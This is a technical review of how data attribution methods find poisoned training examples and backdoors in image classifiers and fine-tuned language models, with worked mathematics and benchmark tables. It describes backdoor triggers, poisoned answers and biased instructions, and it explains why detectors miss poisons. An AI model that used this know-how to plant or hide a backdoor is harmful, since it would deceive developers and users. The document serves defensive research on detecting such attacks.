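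It flagged about 2,800 images for the patch backdoor, including nearly all of the poisons. Against Witches' Brew, it found only a fifth of the poisons, and its ranking was worse than chance, with a randomly chosen poison outranking a randomly chosen clean image only 38% of the time. The researchers argue that only a few of these poisons were responsible for the attack, since removing the ones it found stopped the attack.

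Attribution is more precise when it uses several bad outputs instead of one. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned, EK-FAC had a precision of 22% with one misclassified image. Using ten misclassified images and keeping only the training examples that scored high across them raised precision to 49%, with recall still at 97%.

A known poison was a less reliable query than a misclassified image. When the query was a Witches' Brew poison instead, the recall of Δ-Influence fell from 19% to 8% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 62% to 84% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A defender who has found a few poisons may therefore do better to find out what they make the model do and use that output as the query.

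### When clean examples support the wrong answer

Clean examples with the attacker's label can also score high on the query, because they can push the model towards that label in general. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that GAS did less well when the training data were unbalanced.

The same problem arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data. An honest participant with many examples of the attacker's label can score as high as a malicious one. One solution is to add a second query that pairs a random input with the same label. The honest participant's data supports the label on both inputs, while the malicious participant's data supports it mainly on the misclassified input.

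Like Δ-Influence, this method compares two scores. An example can score high on the bad output because it supports the attacker's label for every input, so a score that is high only for this input is stronger evidence that the example is a poison.

### From small classifiers to larger models

All these tests used classifiers, and the largest model in Hammoudeh and Lowd's study had 125 million parameters. A method that ranks examples almost perfectly in a small dataset may not be accurate enough for a large one. Suppose one clean example in 100,000 outranks all the poisons. That rate would produce less than one false alarm on average among the 67,000 examples in the text experiment. It would put 1,000 clean documents above the poisons in a corpus of 100 million documents, where Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that 250 poisons could be enough to insert a backdoor.

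Computation also grows, because GAS needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. Scoring one text query took almost eight hours on a single old graphics processor. Rose and colleagues extended GAS to identify which of several data owners had supplied the poisons, and found that gradients from the last one or two layers generally worked almost as well as full gradients. Using only those layers takes much less computation, but Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the layer with the strongest signal depends on the attack.

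The tests also assume the defender knows that an attack caused the bad prediction. Attribution ranks some training examples highest even when the prediction is an ordinary error and the data contain no poisons. Rose and colleagues therefore score ordinary errors made by clean models and set their threshold so that only 0.1% of those errors lead to a false accusation. This requires models known to be clean.

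## Do Bayesian attribution methods find poisons more reliably?

Most of the attribution scores described so far come from a single training run. Because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, a second run on the same data can give an example a very different score. Bayesian methods try to address this by considering many plausible models instead of one. One of these methods found nearly all the poisons in a backdoor test, but a simple similarity score did almost as well, so the Bayesian part may have contributed little to the result.

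### How much scores change between training runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image networks on about 1,000 handwritten characters, changing only the random starting parameters between runs. On MNIST digits, the average correlation between two runs was 0.04 for leave-one-out effects and 0.02 for influence functions. The 10% of examples with the largest leave-one-out effects overlapped by 19% between runs, compared with 10% expected by chance. TracInCP was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.78 and an overlap of 56%.

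They suggested averaging scores over several states of the model. This improved poison detection for all the methods, but only TracIn then worked on both of their datasets. Some of the most stable scores, including the cosine similarity between gradients, were among the worst at finding poisons, which conflicts with Hammoudeh and Lowd's good results for cosine similarity.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat an example's leave-one-out effect as a random variable. The training data determine a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, instead of one best setting. To approximate it, they trained networks from 10 starting points, both with and without a given example, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave them 50 models with the example and 50 without it.

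For every pair of a training image and a test image, they then tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The result is a p-value, which is small when the effect stands out from the noise. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The averages over all pairs were:

| What varied between runs | Digits, 150 training images | CIFAR-10, 500 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
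| Only the make-up of the training batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Attribution was noisier for larger models. On the digits, when only the batches varied, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer. A minority of pairs had a consistent effect in most experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise using attribution only for these.

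Defenders are in a somewhat better position than these figures suggest. An attacker can't choose the developer's random seed, so a set of poisons has to work across seeds, and its joint effect must be well above the noise between them. But masking can make the effect of removing one poison so small that noise easily hides it.

The cosine similarity between gradients was much more stable than the effect it was supposed to estimate. When the starting parameters varied between runs on the digit data, its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true leave-one-out effect. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. But the stability may help find poisons, because a poison and a triggered query can push the parameters in the same direction in every run, even if removing the poison has no measurable effect.

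### The Bayesian influence function

The classical influence function estimates how one trained model's parameters shift when an example gets more weight. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how the average output over the posterior shifts.

To derive the formula, give each training example *z*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ, which is normally 1. Let π(θ) be the prior, which describes how plausible each parameter setting is before training. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the posterior is proportional to

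*u*(θ) = π(θ) exp(−Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *L*(*z*ᵢ; θ)).

The average of an output *g* over the posterior is

E[*g*] = ∫ *g*(θ) *u*(θ) dθ / ∫ *u*(θ) dθ.

Differentiating *u* with respect to *w*ᵢ multiplies it by −*L*(*z*ᵢ; θ). Writing *L*ᵢ for that example's loss, the quotient rule gives

∂E[*g*]/∂*w*ᵢ = −E[*g* *L*ᵢ] + E[*g*] E[*L*ᵢ] = −Cov(*g*, *L*ᵢ).

The influence of an example is therefore minus the covariance between the output and that example's loss. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, which reverses the sign. If *g* is the loss on the query, the estimated effect of removal is the covariance of the two losses. A poison scores high if the parameter settings that fit it badly also fit the attacker's answer badly.

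The mean of *n* numbers gives a simple check. Assume normal noise with variance 1 and a flat prior, which favours no value over another. The posterior for the mean θ is then normal, centred on the sample mean x̄, with variance 1/*n*. Let δ be θ − x̄. The loss on *x*ᵢ is

½(*x*ᵢ − θ)² = ½(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² − (*x*ᵢ − x̄)δ + ½δ².

Only the middle term covaries with θ, because the first is constant and the last is symmetric around zero. The covariance is −(*x*ᵢ − x̄)/*n*, so the influence is (*x*ᵢ − x̄)/*n*, the same as the classical answer. In the list where 900 replaced the 9, the 900 gets a score of 796/9, or about 88.4, while removing it would actually lower the mean by 99.5.

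The two methods also agree exactly on the line with two poisons. Under the same assumptions, the slope has a posterior variance of 1/210, and the covariance formula gives each poison the classical score of 0.023, but removing both poisons changes the slope by 0.952. Averaging over plausible parameters does not remove masking, because the formula still describes a small change in one example's weight while the others stay in place.

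### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

A neural network's posterior is too complicated to calculate, so Kreer and colleagues draw samples from it near the trained model:

1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch, pull the parameters slightly back towards their starting point, and add random noise.
3. Record the loss on the query and on every training example being scored.
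4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then compute the covariances.

This procedure needs no Hessian because the samples already reflect the curvature of the loss. The noise moves the parameters far in directions where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep. The pull towards the starting point keeps the parameters from drifting away in completely flat directions. Kreer and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the result is the classical influence function with damping, where the damping constant is the strength of the pull.

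The method therefore inherits the low-loss penalty. The loss on a well-fitted example hardly varies between samples, which keeps its covariance with anything else small. Suppose four samples produce these losses:

| | Losses in the four samples | Covariance with the query | Correlation with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | |
| Poison | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.0125 | 1.00 |
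| Clean example | 2, 4, 1, 5 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The clean example scores 60 times higher than the poison by covariance. Correlation divides out the size of the variation, much as GAS divides each gradient by its length, and ranks the poison first. Kreer and colleagues also define this normalised version and use it for their illustrations.

The method also doesn't account for all of the randomness in training. Its samples stay close to one trained model, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the starting parameters caused more of the variation than the batches did.

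### What the tests covered

None of Kreer and colleagues' tests involved poisons. In their main experiment, they retrained a small image network on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checked how well each method predicted the results. The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and plain gradient similarity. On a language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

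On the largest language model tested for speed, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but the test scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries. A defender searching a training set has far more examples and perhaps just one query. The test used 2,000 samples, so scoring a million examples the same way would require two billion evaluations of the model.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) applies the method to backdoors, but to detect triggered inputs to a finished model rather than poisoned training examples. The detector pairs each new input with the model's own answer and measures how strongly the loss on that pair correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way. Across seven image attacks and four datasets,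 the detector had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

A detector like this could supply the bad output that attribution needs as a query. It may also suggest a way around masking, because Keenan and colleagues' sampling uses the curvature of the loss on trusted data alone, which poisons don't affect. In the line example, the clean points contribute a curvature of only 10. Dividing by 10 instead of 210 raises each poison's score from 0.023 to 0.476, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of 0.952. Keenan and colleagues did not test whether this would help rank poisons in a neural network's training data.

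The choice of checkpoint also matters. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the Bayesian influence function to follow a toy network as it learned facts about animals and plants. An example about a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered that learning once the network began to separate mammals from birds. A score from the final model alone can therefore miss an example's earlier effect or give it the wrong sign.

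### InfoLoss: scoring by lost information

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much less certain the model would be about a query without some of its training data. They call this quantity InfoLoss. For a set of examples *S* it is the rise in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, when *S* is withheld:

InfoLoss(*S*) = *H*[*f*(*q*) | all data except *S*] − *H*[*f*(*q*) | all data],

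where *f*(*q*) is the model's output on the query. A trained network gives a single output and no uncertainty, so Tailor and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. They build it from the gradients of the trained network's output. Two inputs count as similar if the same small change in the parameters would affect the outputs on both. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, so the score simplifies to

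InfoLoss(*S*) = ½ ln(*v*₋S / *v*),

where *v* is the variance of the output on the query with all the data and *v*₋S is the variance without *S*.

For the line fitted to thirteen points, a flat prior and noise of variance 1 give the slope a variance of 1/211, where 211 is the total curvature. Removing one poison lowers the curvature to 111, so each poison scores ½ ln(211/111), or 0.32. The unusual clean point, which ranked above both poisons by influence, scores only 0.002.

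InfoLoss also partly deals with masking, because Tailor and colleagues select examples one at a time and rescore the rest after each choice. In the line example, withholding the first poison raises the score of the second from 0.32 to 1.16.

The score doesn't depend on *y*, so a correct point at *x* = 10 would score as high as a poison there. In a classifier, InfoLoss likewise doesn't depend on the training label. It measures how much information an input gives the model about the query, whether the input's label is right or wrong. It also has no sign, so it can't separate examples that support the attacker's answer from those that oppose it.

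Tailor and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor in CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, they chose a different 3-by-3 pattern of black and white pixels, added it to 50 training images of that class, and gave those images the label of the next class, so cats with the cat pattern were labeled "deer". The 500 poisons made up 1% of the training set, and the attack worked almost every time.

The task was to find, for each of 100 triggered test images, the 50 poisons with the same pattern. The table shows recall among the top 50 examples and then the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top-ranked example is always a poison and 0.5 if the first poison is always in second place. InfoGain is a variant that needs less computation and measures how much uncertainty a set of examples would remove if the model had seen nothing else.

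| Method | Recall in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Representation similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| InfoGain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| InfoGain, approximate | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

EK-FAC often placed one poison near the top but found only about three of the 50 on average.

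### Is the gain due to Bayes or to similarity?

The table suggests that most of the gain comes from similarity. Representation similarity is not Bayesian, but it misses fewer than one poison in 50 and does slightly better than InfoGain, which is Bayesian. Scores that depend on how badly the model fits a training example do much worse than scores that don't. The low-loss penalty should produce this difference, because a successfully backdoored model fits its poisons well.

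Tailor and colleagues' own mathematics supports this reading. They prove that when the assumed noise in the Gaussian process is large, InfoLoss ranks sets of examples by their summed squared similarity to the query. They also show that, for a model with one output, dividing influence scores by the lengths of the gradients cancels the model's errors, so the labels affect only the sign. GAS works on the same principle, so it is the obvious method to compare with InfoLoss, but the test didn't include it.

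TRAK's results support the same conclusion. Besides running the backdoor test, Tailor and colleagues removed the highest-scoring clean images for ordinary CIFAR-10 queries and retrained the network to see whether its predictions changed. TRAK did almost as well as InfoLoss on this second test, but no better than chance at finding backdoor poisons. It can evidently find influential images, so something about the poisons must have caused it to fail. The comparison was not entirely fair to TRAK, because the researchers ran it on one model instead of averaging over several as its designers intended.

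The backdoor test was also easier than it appears. Picking 50 images at random from all 50,000 would find only 0.1% of the relevant poisons, but the random ranking found 1.1%. This suggests that each method searched only about 5,000 images, probably those with the attacker's label. If so, for a triggered cat, each method searched among ordinary deer and 50 cats labelled "deer", and could find the poisons by recognising cats without responding to the trigger.

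A harder test would include clean cats with the right label. They would resemble the query without supporting the wrong answer, and a score that ignores labels could confuse them with the poisons. Restricting this test to one label may have removed that difficulty for both InfoLoss and representation similarity.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

An average can hide differences that matter to a defender. Suppose removing one example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one training run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both removals have the same average effect. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) use such a case to argue that an influence score should compare whole distributions.

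f-INE treats influence as a hypothesis test. It measures how easily an observer could tell from the effect on the query whether training had included an example. The score μ is the distance between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 that are as easy to tell apart as training with and without the example. A score of 0 means the observer can't tell whether the example was included.

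Retraining hundreds of times would take too long, so f-INE collects its data in one training run. At each checkpoint, it measures how closely a batch's gradients align with the query's gradient, once with the example in the batch and once without. It then subtracts the corresponding values from a second model to reduce trends the two models share. The spread in the measurements therefore comes mainly from different points in training, and only indirectly represents how they would vary across random seeds.

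The researchers tested f-INE on poisoned instructions for a language model. They added 50 examples with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and responses, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. They did the same for abortion. They used ten multiple-choice questions about each subject as queries and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages the cosine similarities between gradients.

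For Biden, the top-ranked 20% of the data contained over 60% of the poisons with f-INE and 44% with LESS, compared with the 20% expected from a random selection. Panda and colleagues also report an advantage for f-INE on abortion. The f-INE scores varied less across three training runs, with an average coefficient of variation 64% lower than for LESS.

The gain may come from catching poisons whose gradient similarity is ordinary on average but unusually high at some checkpoints. One such poison was a short story about Biden's childhood with only a hint of cynicism. It scored 0.04 under LESS, which uses the average similarity, but 2.64 under f-INE, enough to place it in the top tenth.

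Both methods used gradient similarities from the same kind of training run, so this comparison is better evidence for taking variation into account than the InfoLoss test is. A defender would still have a lot of work, because a fifth of this dataset is a little over 200 examples and about 30 of them would be poisons. Deleting all 200 or so would remove some 180 clean examples and leave about 20 poisons behind.

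### Posteriors can break down too

Considering many plausible models does not by itself make training more robust, because every one of those models depends on the same poisoned data. For example, when estimating a mean with normal noise and a flat prior, the posterior average is the sample mean. Its breakdown point is 1/*n*, so a single poisoned example can shift it arbitrarily far.

An informative prior helps only a little. For the numbers 1 to 9 again, with noise of variance 1 and a prior centred on 5, also with variance 1, the prior counts as one extra observation of 5. The posterior average is (5 + 45)/10 = 5. Changing the 9 to 900 moves it to (5 + 936)/10 = 94.1, whereas without the prior the average would have moved to 104. Each further increase of 10 in the bad value raises the posterior average by 1, without limit.

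The posterior's standard deviation is 0.32 in both cases because, with normal noise of known size, it depends on the number of observations and not on their values. The posterior has moved far from eight of the nine numbers without becoming less certain. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how attackers can deliberately exploit this kind of dependence on the data.

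For the same reason, InfoLoss can't identify the bad value here. Withholding any one of the nine numbers raises the variance from 1/10 to 1/9, so all nine get a score of 0.05. The Bayesian influence function does identify it, giving the 900 a score of 80.6 and the rest scores between −9.3 and −8.6.

A likelihood with heavier tails, such as Student's *t* distribution, makes the posterior more robust to occasional extreme values. But as with Ghosh and Jana's modified loss, a very distant value then gets a score close to zero, so the defender can no longer use the score to identify it.

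## Does attribution find poisons in language model training data?

In language models, attribution's rankings of poisons have ranged from perfect to no better than chance. Much of this variation comes from how closely the poisons resemble the query and which part of the model's output the score measures. Almost all the evidence comes from small fine-tuning sets, as in Panda and colleagues' test of f-INE.

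### One trigger or several

Li and colleagues also tested backdoors in their 2024 study of influence functions in language models. They added trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" to the ends of harmful requests, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on them, and used new requests with a trigger as queries. The training sets had one, three or five trigger phrases. A retrieved training example counted as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query.

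The table gives recall, in percent, within the top k examples of each ranking, where k is the number of examples with the right trigger. LiSSA and DataInf both approximate influence functions.

| Method | Llama-2, 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers | Mistral, 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 73 | 21 | 25 | 73 | 28 | 19 |
| LiSSA | 73 | 24 | 25 | 73 | 28 | 19 |
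| DataInf | 76 | 35 | 27 | 79 | 28 | 18 |
| Representation similarity | 100 | 99 | 91 | 98 | 95 | 89 |

If the five groups were equally large, picking poisons without regard to their trigger would give a recall of 20%. The gradient-based methods therefore could barely distinguish between triggers when there were five.

LiSSA did almost exactly as well as the plain dot product, which suggests that the inverse Hessian contributed very little. Li and colleagues attribute this to damping. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and they argue that the loss is then nearly flat in most directions. The damped formula divides by almost the same constant in all of those directions, so its ranking is close to that of the plain dot product.

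Representation similarity worked less well when the bad examples didn't share a trigger. In a second test, the researchers mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 230 ordinary ones and used other harmful requests as queries. The top-ranked example was harmful for 98% of queries with Llama-2 and 96% with Mistral. But the top 20 contained only 51% of the harmful examples with Llama-2 and 16% with Mistral, compared with 8% for random selection.

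### Representation gradient tracing

Representation similarity takes no account of what the model is supposed to answer. In 2025 the same group proposed a way to add this information. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, call it representation gradient tracing, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer. On a small sample of data, compare each layer's activations with those of the layer before, and take the layer where the two differ most. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
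2. For each training example, record the activations at the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole input, including any trigger.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. This describes how the model's internal state would have to change to make that response more likely.
4. Join the two lists of numbers into one signature, *h*(*z*).
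5. Compute a signature for the query in the same way, using the bad response, and rank the training examples by the cosine similarity between *h*(*z*) and *h*(*q*).

The gradient in step 3 has one entry for each activation, a few thousand in all, instead of one for each of the model's billions of parameters.

For the backdoor test, the researchers took 5,000 instructions with their answers from a public dataset and poisoned 250 of them, or 5%. They put "TY" at the start of each poisoned prompt and the insult "You are stupid!" into its answer. In all three models they fine-tuned, the backdoor worked on more than 99% of new prompts with the trigger. Each query was one of these prompts with its insulting answer. The table gives the AUPRC, which would be about 0.05 for a random ranking.

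| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| TracIn | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| LESS | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.048 |
| Representation gradient tracing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Representation gradient tracing ranked at least 99.7% of the poisons in its top 250 examples, while no method based on parameter gradients ranked more than 8% of them that high.

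### Why the similarity scores won

An example's parameter gradient is an average over its tokens, and Li and colleagues found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients. Ranking examples by dot product can therefore put a short, harmless response above a long, poisoned one.

That can't be the whole explanation, because LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, and it did hardly better than chance. Averaging is probably a bigger problem. Apart from the insult, a poisoned answer is an ordinary answer to an ordinary request, so most of its gradient reflects ordinary behaviour. When the same researchers planted 250 harmful answers instead of the backdoor, nearly all of each answer was harmful, and LESS reached an AUPRC of 0.59 to 0.73.

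Representation gradient tracing avoids this dilution by using only two positions. At the end of the prompt, "TY" has changed the activations of every poison and every query in much the same way, while clean examples lack that change. Low loss doesn't hide the poisons either, since a model that has learned the backdoor well may separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones even more sharply.

But the shared trigger also makes the test very easy. Anyone who had seen one of the insulting outputs could have searched the training data for prompts that begin with "TY" and found all 250 poisons without any attribution. The clean examples had no such prefix, so we can't tell from the perfect score whether the method finds the examples that caused the behaviour or just the ones with the trigger.

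A third test in the same study had no artificial trigger. The training data mixed 100 false statements, such as answers that call silver "Na" (the symbol for sodium), with 900 ordinary examples. Representation gradient tracing scored between 0.93 and 1.00, while the best parameter-gradient method in each case scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Here too, the poisons shared an obvious feature, since they were all about silver or all about Canada.

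### Neutral words and unsafe data

The leading methods for finding unsafe training data usually rely on classifiers, which recognise only the kinds of harm defined in advance and take a lot of computation to train. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed attribution as an alternative in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*.

But representations can suffer from dilution as well. The revised version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, traces the problem to neutral words. An unsafe text has a few words that make it unsafe and many others that it shares with any fluent text. A small example shows the effect. Suppose a neutral word has the representation (1, 0) and an unsafe word has (0, 1), and average them over texts of ten words:

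| Text | Unsafe words | Average representation | Cosine similarity with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2 of 10 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| Unsafe training example | 1 of 10 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| Clean training example | 0 of 10 | (1, 0) | 0.97 |

The unsafe example scores only 0.02 higher than the clean one, so small differences in subject or style could easily reverse the order. If one could remove the neutral part, the unsafe example would match the query perfectly and the clean one would have nothing left to match.

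The revised method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces this noise in the representations of both the training examples and a small set of known unsafe examples. According to the paper, it beats the leading alternatives, most of them classifiers, at detecting jailbreak data (examples in which a model complies with requests it should refuse). The text of these examples is still recognisably unsafe, whereas a backdoor can use words that are harmless on their own, which makes it much less clear which words count as noise.

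### When clean examples look like the poisons

Real fine-tuning sets often contain safe examples that closely resemble unsafe ones, because developers add refusals of harmful requests to make models safer. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, measured how much this matters. They planted fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used other known unsafe examples as the query. They then repeated the test with refusals of toxic requests among the clean data. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as average AUPRC over several sources of unsafe data, were:

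| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Representation similarity was nearly perfect until the lookalikes were added, and then many of the examples it ranked highest were refusals. The two classifiers were hardly affected. They classify each example by whether it is harmful, so they don't flag a refusal just because the request was toxic. Another classifier, OpenAI's moderation service, did poorly, scoring below 0.3 in both versions.

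The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* supports the same conclusion. It compared ways to find data that makes a model broadly misaligned in a mix that also contained harmless data. A language model asked to judge the examples found the bad data better than any attribution method tested. A probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations, came second.

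These results are a good reason to try a classifier before attribution when the bad data are visibly bad. We can infer much less from them about backdoors, whose poisons may be ordinary text with one odd detail, or about data that show no visible sign of poison.

Jiao and colleagues found a similar problem with shared words when they traced facts. In earlier benchmarks, the training sentences that supported a fact often used the same words as the query, so a keyword search could do as well as attribution. To break this overlap, Jiao and colleagues replaced names consistently in the training data, for example "Microsoft" with "Google". On Llama-3.1-8B, the keyword search BM25 then found 31% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity each found about 63%. On the smaller Pythia-1B, gradient cosine similarity found 49% and representation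 similarity 38%. So the advantage of similarity over gradients depends partly on how much superficial matches improve scores on the test.

### A backdoor with harmless triggers in the clean data

The most informative test for backdoors is in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). Li, Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor that needs both a trigger and a particular context to activate, and put the same trigger into clean examples where it does nothing.

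They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. A question might ask which of two things is alive, a mug or a gorilla. Each prompt began with a context label, either "Review Set" or "Practice Set". Some prompts also had a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, which served as the trigger. Both the labels and the notes ended in a code word that varied, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed string. The training set contained:

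- 500 poisons, with the "Review Set" label, the trigger and a wrong answer
- 500 harmless lookalikes, with the "Practice Set" label, the trigger and the right answer
- 4,000 clean examples with no trigger, half with each label

Each poisoned response gave a correct explanation but the wrong final letter. For example, it might say that a mug is not alive and then give "mug" as the answer. After training, the model gave the attacker's answer to 81% of triggered "Review Set" questions. It answered correctly about 94% of the time when either the trigger or the context was missing.

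A defender looking for these poisons has to decide what to measure. The researchers tried four options: the loss averaged over the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the answer logit and the answer margin. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The answer logit is the score of the attacker's letter, and the answer margin is that score minus the highest score among the other letters. The table gives the AUPRC for detecting the 500 poisons, averaged over three training runs.

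| Method | Whole response | Explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Representation similarity, which doesn't use any of these measures, scored 0.492, and a random ranking scored 0.105.

When the gradient methods used the loss on the whole response, as is usual, representation similarity scored slightly higher than TracIn and much higher than the other gradient methods. But TracIn's score nearly doubled when it used the answer logit instead. Using the logit concentrates the query's gradient on the one letter that the attack altered, whereas the whole-response loss spreads it over a long, normal explanation.

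A comparison of recall that leaves out TracIn is misleading. Among the top 500 examples, TracIn with the answer logit found 84% of the poisons, representation similarity found 49%, and gradient similarity found between 11% and 22%, depending on the measure.

Representation similarity was partly detecting the trigger, whether or not the trigger did any harm. Its top 500 included 21% of the lookalikes, which are harmless examples with a trigger, but only about 4% of the clean examples without one. TracIn with the answer logit flagged 0.1% of the lookalikes. Representation similarity's results also varied more between the three runs, by about 0.28 either way, compared with 0.03 for TracIn with the answer logit.

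It is less clear why TracIn did so much better than the other gradient methods. TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, including some from before the model learned the wrong answers, so the low-loss penalty should affect it less. But the cosine similarity in LESS should reduce that penalty too, and LESS scored only 0.183 on the same measure.

TracIn's success also didn't fully carry over to other models. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.855 with the answer logit, while representation similarity scored 0.258. On Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity did better, scoring 0.626 to TracIn's 0.464. The backdoor was weaker in that model, with an attack success rate of 49%. In all three models, TracIn did far better with the answer logit than with the loss on the whole response.

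The test made the defender's task easier by using multiple-choice questions, where the wrong token is obvious. When a backdoored model writes a page of subtly flawed code, a defender would first have to work out which tokens to measure.

### Influence on what, compared with what?

Li and colleagues argue that many disagreements between attribution methods have little to do with accuracy, because the methods estimate different quantities. They write the influence of example *k* on a query *q* as

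*I*(*q*, *k*) = E[*B*(*q*; θₖ) − *B*(*q*; θ)].

Here θ denotes the parameters of the actual model, and θₖ those of a hypothetical model to compare it with. The average is over any randomness in training. To give this formula a definite value, one has to choose the behaviour *B* to measure, the hypothetical change to example *k*, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. Removing the example and retraining fully gives the leave-one-out effect. Increasing its weight slightly and moving to the new minimum gives the influence function, and taking a single extra training step on the example gives a simple gradient score.

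To see how much these choices matter, the researchers used a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could compute each quantity directly and leave approximation error out of it. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Choice that differs | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.41 |
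| Change to the example | Removal and a larger weight | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One step and settling at the new minimum | 0.04 |

In the last comparison, gradient similarity and the influence function produced almost unrelated rankings, even with every number computed correctly. This is surprising because many people treat gradient similarity as a version of an influence function that takes little compute.

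The choice of query matters just as much. In the backdoor test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers varied both the prompt and the answer whose logit TracIn measured. The AUPRC changed as follows:

| Prompt | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Without the trigger | 0.308 | 0.165 |

On a triggered prompt, the poisons push the model away from the correct answer. If a defender uses that answer as the query to find out why the model failed to give it, a search for supporting examples ranks the poisons near the bottom, which is worse than chance. Representation similarity scored 0.492 on the triggered prompt with either answer, and 0.075 without the trigger.

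No single measure suits every attack. In a separate test, 500 of the 5,000 examples had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations that belonged to other questions. Measuring the answer detected the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for measuring the explanation. For detecting the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.596 when it measured the explanation and 0.242 when it used the answer margin.

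The same framework explains what representation similarity leaves out. For a model with one output, a simple gradient score is proportional to

−*b*(*q*) · *K*(*q*, *z*) · *s*(*z*).

*K* measures how similarly the model processes the query and the training example. The factor *s* is the slope of the training example's loss with respect to the output, so it depends on the example's label and on how well the model already fits it. The factor *b* is the slope of the measured behaviour with respect to the output on the query. Representation similarity uses only a version of *K*, so it can't distinguish a poison from an example with the same trigger and the right answer if the model processes the two the same way.

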